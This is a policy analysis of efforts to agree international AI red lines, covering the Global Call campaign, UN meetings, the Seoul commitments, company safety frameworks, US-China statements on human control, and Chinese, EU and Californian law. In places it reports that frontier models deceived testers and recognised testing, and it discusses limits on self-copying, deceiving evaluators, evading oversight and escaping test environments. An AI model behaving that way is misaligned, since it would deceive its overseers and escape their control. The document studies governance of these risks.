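The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They believe that even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross borders. They point out that states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, despite deep mistrust.

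The organisers' own workshops give this claim some support. They held six in five countries within six months and report that the same six subjects came up independently every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the campaign's published examples already cover all six, so the participants may not have arrived at them independently. It is also easier to agree on a subject than on where to draw a line. The organisers name officials from the EU and seven countries, including Britain, India and Japan, and mention researchers from US and Asian companies, but they do not mention any US or Chinese officials.

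One of these workshops took place at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the closed session, which included 76 experts from governments, AI safety institutes, frontier companies and civil society in 16 countries. According to The Future Society, the specific red lines received "notable support" but not full consensus.

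The discussion of loss of control illustrates the difficulty. Participants considered an outright ban on systems that update their own parameters while running, a ban on hidden communication between systems, and a rule against giving advanced models access to the hardware they run on. But they noted that developers already use AI systems to improve other AI systems, which makes any limit look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security and the race with China as reasons against a limit. They thought any universal red line on loss of control would require coordination between the United States and China, which would be hard to secure.

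For weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to extend the existing conventions to AI through court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker. On military AI, some distrusted UN processes because so many non-democratic states take part in them. That objection conflicts with the aim of finding common ground with China, which would have to take part.

Participants broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They wanted red lines written into government purchasing rules, financing agreements, industry-specific regulations, and model laws that each country could adapt. The Future Society is one of the campaign's organisers. At the session, ten weeks after the launch, experts whom the campaign had brought together considered its main demand unrealistic in the near term.

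States have spent more than a decade discussing one of the ten examples, autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Activists said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A red line that leading military powers resist does not count as a common denominator here, even if most states accept it.

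Governments have moved further on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), commitments at the G7 summit in France included coordinated measures against it. China is not in the G7, but this is one of the few examples for which no state has an obvious reason to want an exception.

Leaving the list open widened support. It allowed Z.ai to sign the same letter as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to appear alongside Taiwan AI Labs. It also hid disagreement, because these signatories would probably disagree about the termination line or any strict limit on self-improvement. States could probably agree on some red lines, but on fewer than the ten examples suggest, and the number of signatures on an open list doesn't show how many.

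### The UN Global Dialogue, July 2026

The organisers proposed that governments endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and help to define them at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would adopt a resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start treaty talks. Even if every step had succeeded, negotiations would only have been starting at the end of 2026, whereas the letter calls for a finished agreement with enforcement. The first step failed because the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments.

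The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) records delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made "red lines" one of the four priorities in his opening speech (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He meant limits that protect human rights. AI must not entrench discrimination, he said, and humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing. He discussed frontier AI under a different priority, safety, and asked for common baselines and common ways to verify risks.

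Civil society groups used the term in much the same way. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a side meeting where participants pressed for agreed red lines and for recognition that human rights law applies to AI. A government could support red lines of this kind without having a view on whether a model may copy itself, so support for "red lines" in Geneva is weak evidence of support for the IDAIS list.

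The campaign had hoped that the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. Two signatories of the Global Call, Bengio and Ressa, chair the panel. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio warned delegates that frontier models had deceived people in tests and recognised when they were being tested, but he added that the panel's first report made no specific policy recommendations and left those to governments.

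The speakers who opened the session on safety focused on making national rules compatible. Costa Rica's co-chair said that the world needs no more AI principles, only "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She proposed that states agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the aim was not to harmonise AI governance into a single model. This approach leads away from what the campaign wants, because compatible rules can still differ between countries, while a red line has to be the same everywhere.

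The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, lists four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries with and without the means to use it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Red lines are not among them. The list covers only shared themes, so individual delegations may still have asked for red lines.

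One reason for the result is that governments came with other priorities. In the consultations before the meeting, they put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Many countries have no frontier developer to restrain and are more worried about being left behind. The format made agreement harder still. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" that week, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

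### The General Assembly, September 2026

Sitting political leaders came closest to the Global Call on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa among the 22 who endorsed it. They want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

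These thresholds would trigger a meeting, but the leaders do not say what the thresholds are or what governments should forbid once a system has crossed them. The text is not binding, and its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The text could become the joint statement by willing states that the campaign proposed, but it would first need a list of prohibitions and a decision to negotiate.

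Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text, though Stubb said he hoped both would join. Britain and France did not endorse it either. The organisers of the Global Call argue that coalitions of smaller states can produce treaties without the great powers, as they did with landmines. That approach works less well for frontier AI. According to figures the Costa Rican co-chair gave in Geneva, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The two countries also held about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A coalition without them could set conditions for selling models in its own markets, but it could not stop a dangerous training run in California or Beijing.

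The US and Chinese governments set out their positions at the Security Council on 23 September, a day after President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. His position leaves more room for an agreement, but emergency response deals with an incident after it has begun, and a call for stronger frameworks does not commit China to any particular prohibition.

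At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, a red line on use. The campaign's organisers had earlier counted China's premier Li Qiang and US Vice President Vance among the leaders who favoured binding international guardrails. After Kratsios's speech, it is hard to see what binding rules the US government would accept.

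### The deadline in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, there is no public sign of an international agreement on red lines. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the month, is already calling for action by a later date. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) appeared on 24 November, so the year he named would run until late 2027.

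The Future Society's list of opportunities for 2026 ends with the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December in the United States, whose government opposes a global regulator. In principle, the General Assembly could still adopt a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations. That would meet the organisers' timetable but fall well short of the enforced agreement proposed in the letter. The campaign's next opportunities will be in 2027, when Britain intends to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency and the UN plans to hold the next Global Dialogue in New York in May.

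## Intolerable-risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments

Companies and governments made separate promises about severe AI risks at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen months before the Global Call. In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies each promised to set risk thresholds for their own models. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later, ministers said they planned to work out thresholds together.

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would agree on where risks become severe. A government could therefore call a risk severe without requiring any company to withhold a model.

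### What a company promises

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages severe risks, before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The main promises follow four steps in the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments.

1. Assess the risks. Before it deploys a model, and "as appropriate" before and during training, the company considers what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how well the safeguards work.
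2. Set thresholds. The company decides at what point a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose that point and gives examples of situations that would exceed it. It also monitors how close its models are.
3. Plan to stay below them. The company describes its safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased models from theft.
4. Decide what to do when a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk, after safeguards, is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

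Only the last step contains a prohibition, and it applies only when safeguards fail. According to the UK government, Yoshua Bengio welcomed it as companies' promise to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". He added that regulation would have to accompany it.

The company itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks. It may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why.

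Under the commitments, companies' thresholds should be consistent with the international agreements their home governments have joined, which could bring American and Chinese thresholds closer together. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons therefore give OpenAI and Z.ai a common starting point, but no equivalent treaty covers self-copying AI.

### A worked example: Google's cyber threshold

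Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which describes versions 2 and 3 of the framework, when a model reaches one of these levels, Google has to plan safeguards or suspend deployment until it has addressed the risks. One level concerns models that significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes this help as reducing attackers' costs or resources by a factor of ten or more.

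Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group needs $1 million to carry out such an attack and that a new model would reduce this to $100,000. The model would then have reached the threshold. Google might train it to refuse suspicious requests, monitor how people use it and restrict some functions to customers it has checked. If these safeguards raised the amount needed to $800,000, Google could judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold and release the model. If they made little difference, Google would have to hold the model back while it looked for better safeguards.

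The model's underlying ability is the same with or without safeguards. A strict reading of the Beijing red line on cyberattacks would rule out a model able to carry out such an attack autonomously, however good its safeguards, so Google would have to remove the ability or abandon the model.

Google also sets an alert level below the threshold, to give itself time to prepare. Tech Policy Press reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Google released in March 2025, passed the alert level for cyberattacks. Releasing it did not break Google's commitments, because an alert means only that a model is approaching the threshold.

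A more recent case involves much greater abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Thresholds are meant to work this way, with a dangerous ability leading to restrictions and then to a guarded release.

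Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which the company had judged fit for release. The department used export controls, which the United States uses to protect its own security and which do not commit it to any limit that China shares.

### What the laboratories have changed

Since 2024, the leading American developers have weakened their promises to stop. Anthropic went furthest in public. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, replaced this promise with what one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called competitor-contingent "consideration" of a pause. Anthropic may still pause, but its decision can now depend on what its rivals do.

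The reviewers found the same tendency elsewhere. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, so the suspension in the worked example is less certain than it was in 2025. Meta has also retreated from its pause commitments.

The review panel is not neutral, since two of its seven members, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, signed the Global Call. But the companies publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare the versions. The panel also gave credit for improvements. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models it uses only internally. Meta described threats in more detail.

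The new conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy a model when safeguards fail has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. The companies did reserve the right to revise their approach, but the reason they gave was that the science is evolving, which does not cover a rival's behaviour. A company might reply that it still intends to keep the risk below its threshold and has only changed its method. Nobody has the authority to settle the dispute, since the commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty.

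Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these endorsements depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to stop first. A company could in principle keep its 2024 Seoul commitments alone, but a pause on these terms would require an agreement between the United States and China, which does not yet exist.

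### Chinese companies' compliance

Z.ai, one of the three Chinese signatories, had almost nine months to publish a framework before the Paris summit. MLex reported that the UK government added the other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list of signatories only three days before the summit.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other 17 signatories, 12 had. Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had also missed the deadline for publishing one, while IBM and Samsung had published documents on other aspects of AI governance or safety. Because no Chinese signatory had published a framework, there was no published Chinese threshold under the Seoul commitments to compare with an American one.

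The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after it signed. On 16 June the company released GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Z.ai promised to publish a framework whatever it released, so that promise would still apply even if, as the company could argue, its promises about models cover only frontier AI and GLM-5.2 does not qualify because it trails the best closed models.

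Although Z.ai has no such document, it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some safety research and an incident response system. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an open letter in October 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. No corporate leader at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed it. Peng has therefore endorsed a stricter limit than those leaders have, but Z.ai has not stated the level of risk at which it would stop.

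Z.ai largely follows government guidance on extreme risks, which the Future of Life Institute criticises as "complete passivity". This might help an agreement between governments, because Z.ai would probably apply a limit that Beijing adopted. But it also means that a signature from Z.ai is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's best-known developers, have neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign either, but its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the closest Chinese equivalent and defines red lines as "intolerable thresholds".

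### The governments' Ministerial Statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more relevant to an international agreement because governments signed it. In it, ministers recognised that certain capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". Three of the five Beijing red lines, which the scientists had signed ten weeks earlier, have a counterpart in the statement.

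| Beijing red line | Severe risk that the ministers recognised | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance | Autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" | Human permission is enough for the ministers, and they wrote "adaptation" instead of "improve" |
| Unduly increasing its power and influence | None | The ministers left this out |
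| Substantially helping anybody to design weapons of mass destruction | Meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons | The ministers left out states and nuclear weapons, but covered more than design |
| Carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously | None | The ministers left this out |
| Consistently misleading designers or regulators about the other four | Evading human oversight, including through manipulation, deception or getting around safeguards | The ministers did not require the deception to be consistent, and covered a model's tendencies as well as its abilities |

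The overlap is substantial, especially on loss of control. Ministers from 27 countries treated self-copying and evasion of oversight as serious possibilities when many people considered them speculative.

The ministers recognised risks but did not forbid anything. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they would set "red lines", but they had agreed only to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They described even this as an "ambition" to produce proposals before the Paris summit. A government could sign, acknowledge every risk in the table and still allow its companies to build models with all of these capabilities.

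The signatories were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

China attended the ministers' sessions at the Seoul summit, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the UK government confirmed that Chinese officials took part in the discussions on safety. But MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was "not part of the agreements".

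The UK government gave no reason for China's refusal to sign, and no public explanation from Beijing has come to light. China's exclusion from the leaders' session the day before may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts followed the same invitation list as at Bletchley Park in 2023, when China was also invited only to the ministers' meeting. China signed the declaration there. Its refusal in Seoul may have concerned the content, the hosts or relations with Washington, so it is weak evidence that Beijing rejects these particular limits.

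### Agreement when each company sets its own threshold

In 2024, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the commitments established that "the major AI companies around the globe agree on basic safety standards". The companies agreed on a procedure, but their published frameworks show that two companies can follow it and still differ widely.

Google measures how much a model helps an attacker. In 2025 Meta instead measured how far a model could uniquely enable a harmful outcome. If attackers could already get the same help from a rival's model, a new model might reach Google's threshold without reaching Meta's. Meta's method also becomes more permissive as dangerous abilities spread, because a new model is then less likely to be the only one that enables the harm.

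xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has left even more room for judgement. Its framework allowed that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records. A red line by definition excludes this kind of weighing. In 2026 the institute's reviewers still found no procedure at xAI that linked a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

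Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold, although the companies agreed in Seoul that this should be possible. According to the 2026 reviewers, the thresholds are rarely quantitative. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, and the company reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. A Chinese regulator would therefore have to rely on OpenAI's public statements, and an American regulator would know even less about Z.ai.

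Experts have not settled these questions either. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that the amount of computation used in training should not by itself determine whether a system is too dangerous. They disagreed about what role it should play and what companies should do after a breach. Computation is a poor guide to danger. A system's abilities are a better one, but a foreign government would find them much harder to check than computation.

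National law could turn the voluntary frameworks into a domestic duty for OpenAI or Google. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, and several Western developers expanded theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Such laws would not bring Western thresholds closer to Chinese ones, because the Chinese signatories have published no frameworks to enforce.

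When the companies signed, Yi Zeng said that their thresholds "need to be interoperable", so that one company's safety would also protect others. For that, the companies would have to use the same tests and stop at similar levels of risk. The Seoul commitments are good evidence that a few Chinese developers will sign up to the same procedure as their American rivals, but not that companies in the two countries would stop at the same point.

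## The case that governments already share some limits

China and the United States have each publicly accepted that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. People who think that governments already share some red lines on AI start with this example and argue that there are others. Both countries have renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty and signed a declaration on catastrophic risks from AI, and official texts on both sides warn of systems that escape human control. If this view is right, the Global Call mostly asks governments to write down and extend limits that they have partly accepted.

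### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

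Each government published the limit in its own account, although the presidents did not sign a joint document. Publishing it is enough for the second of the four levels of commitment, a public political promise. The limit is a red line on use, and the leaders made no exception for emergencies or for systems that perform better than people.

However, the limit covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. An AI system could still detect an apparent attack, estimate where the missiles will land and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or refuse. On other military uses of AI, Biden and Xi agreed only to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

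The Western nuclear powers had already gone further. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. That promise covers some of the earlier steps. A month after the Lima meeting, Biden signed a defence act that makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. China has published no comparable law.

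Both governments have selfish reasons to keep their promise not to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. A leader who hands over that decision gives up personal power, and a malfunction in either country could destroy both. The promise therefore requires less trust than a promise to give up a useful technology would. But neither side can inspect the other's command systems, so the promise remains unverified.

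### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments published a list of outcomes. Both lists include a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither sets a limit on what AI may do. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet that contains the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

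The two governments disagreed even about the technology's name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Xinhua kept the term AI. The disagreement is minor, but it shows that one government's report of an agreement is not enough evidence that the other agreed.

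At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the US and China should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the two leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). In the Chinese account summarised in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, however, this was something Xi said during the talks. China's own list of eight outcomes does not include it, and no matching American statement has been found.

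### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China confirmed this, the 2024 limit would extend from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general.

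Bessent described the agreement in three ways, and each would forbid something different.

1. Humans are involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. This would rule out a drone that selects and attacks a target by itself.
2. AI is not "autonomous for major military actions". The drone might then be allowed, depending on what counts as major.
3. Nobody launches a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A commander who approved an operation at the start could leave every later decision to machines.

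The third version is the easiest for either government to accept, because it would change little. The first would be difficult for the United States to accept. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. It also mentions two Senate bills meant to protect human judgement and accountability in the US military, neither of which has passed.

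The Chinese account is broader and less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), has the same sentence and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. Neither report mentions military decisions. Both present human control as Xi's position, and the only agreement they describe between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

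No written statement released after the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China is not known to have confirmed it. Bessent may still be right, since governments often leave parts of a conversation out of their public accounts. But China would face no consequences for breaking a promise it has not acknowledged.

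Separately, Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their contents or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This was a change, as he had long argued that regulation would help China. But at the summit in Shenzhen that week he had also rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

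The table separates what both governments have confirmed from what only one of them has reported.

| Statement | US account | Chinese account | Shared commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Nov 2024) | Both leaders affirmed it | An official summary made the same point | Level 2 |
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Sept 2026) | Agreed | Agreed | Level 2, but it sets no limit on AI |
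| Preventing misuse and abuse of AI (Sept 2026) | No matching statement found | Wang Yi says that the leaders agreed | Below level 1: one side only |
| AI always remains under human control (Sept and Nov 2026) | No matching general statement found | Xi's own position | Below level 1: one side only |
| Humans are involved in military decisions (Nov 2026) | Bessent says that the leaders agreed | Not in Xinhua's reports | Level 1 at most |
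| "Joint guardrails" (Nov 2026) | Trump says that the leaders agreed | No confirmation found | Below level 1: one side only |

The military limit reaches level 1 only on a generous reading. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, which would apply to military AI too, so his principle seems to include at least Bessent's weakest version. An argument that the two governments share more than the nuclear limit should rely on this inference, not on the claim that China has confirmed an agreement.

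The inference has a gap, because humans can have control without being involved in each decision. For example, a commander who can shut down a group of drones has some control over them without taking part in each decision to fire. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, he warned, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

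### The summit declarations

More governments have signed the declarations from the international AI summits, which address the dangers of AI more broadly. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the most useful for this argument. In it, China, the United States and 26 other countries recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of keeping AI in line with human intentions.

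| Declaration | Who signed | China | United States | What the signatories commit to | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies based on risk | 2, but it sets no limit on AI |
| Paris, Feb 2025 | About 60 countries, including France and India, and the EU | Yes | No | Pursue AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable, and narrow digital divides | 1 between China and the US |
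| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | No concrete commitments | 2, but it sets no limit on AI |

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement had almost the same signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland signed only at Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand signed only in Seoul. Britain and the United States declined to sign in Paris. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

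At Bletchley, governments promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but left each country to choose its own policy. The declaration is therefore good evidence that Beijing and Washington recognised some of the same dangers, but not that they accepted the same prohibitions. More countries signed the later New Delhi declaration, but its promises were weaker.

A UN General Assembly resolution from March 2024 comes closer to a prohibition. The United States led the drafting, China co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so this is another level 2 commitment. States can also disagree about what human rights law requires. China has never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights,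 and the United States has never ratified the one on economic and social rights.

### China's guidance on loss of control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best official evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024, six months after the scientists signed the Beijing red lines. The framework warned that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The ministers in Seoul did not include power seeking in their list of severe risks.

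Versions 2.0 and 3.0 bring the official Chinese text closer to the scientists' concerns. The risks they name include AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and escape restricted test environments. The first two correspond to the Beijing lines on self-improvement and deception. The third could be a first step towards a system copying itself elsewhere.

The framework is guidance that describes risks and recommends ways to manage them. A developer that builds a self-improving model does not break a legal rule by departing from it, so the framework stays at level 1. It still matters for the argument because its drafters worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, whereas the Beijing red lines came from people who could not speak for the government.

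Guidance can also become firmer in China. In 2024 the same committee published technical safety requirements for generative AI services, which became a national standard in 2025. Even that standard is formally only recommended, and it deals largely with training data and prohibited content. The framework could follow the same path, but it has not yet produced a binding limit on self-improvement or deception.

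### Western law

The EU has gone furthest in turning red lines into law. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 of its AI Act bans eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality
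- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race or political opinions
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement

The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may identify people in real time to search for a kidnapped child, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover AI in nuclear weapons.

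None of the eight bans resembles a Beijing red line. The act covers the scientists' concerns in its rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The preamble gives self-replication as an example of systemic risk. Companies may still build a model that can copy itself if they manage the danger adequately, so these rules require safeguards but don't set red lines.

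These duties also apply to American and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU, so developers from both countries can have the same legal duties there. This gives European law some force outside Europe, but it does not commit the American or Chinese government to anything, and the two governments have not agreed to similar duties themselves.

Californian law comes closest to the Chinese framework in the dangers it describes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must report this to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.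 Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The Chinese framework recommends precautions against much the same dangers, while the Californian law requires plans and reports, and neither forbids developers to build such models.

The table rates each domestic text on its own, not as part of a shared limit.

| Jurisdiction | Text | Status | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
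| China | AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Names loss-of-control risks and recommends precautions | 1 |
| EU | AI Act, Article 5 | Law | Bans eight uses | 3 |
| EU | AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Law | Requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks | 3, for safeguards |
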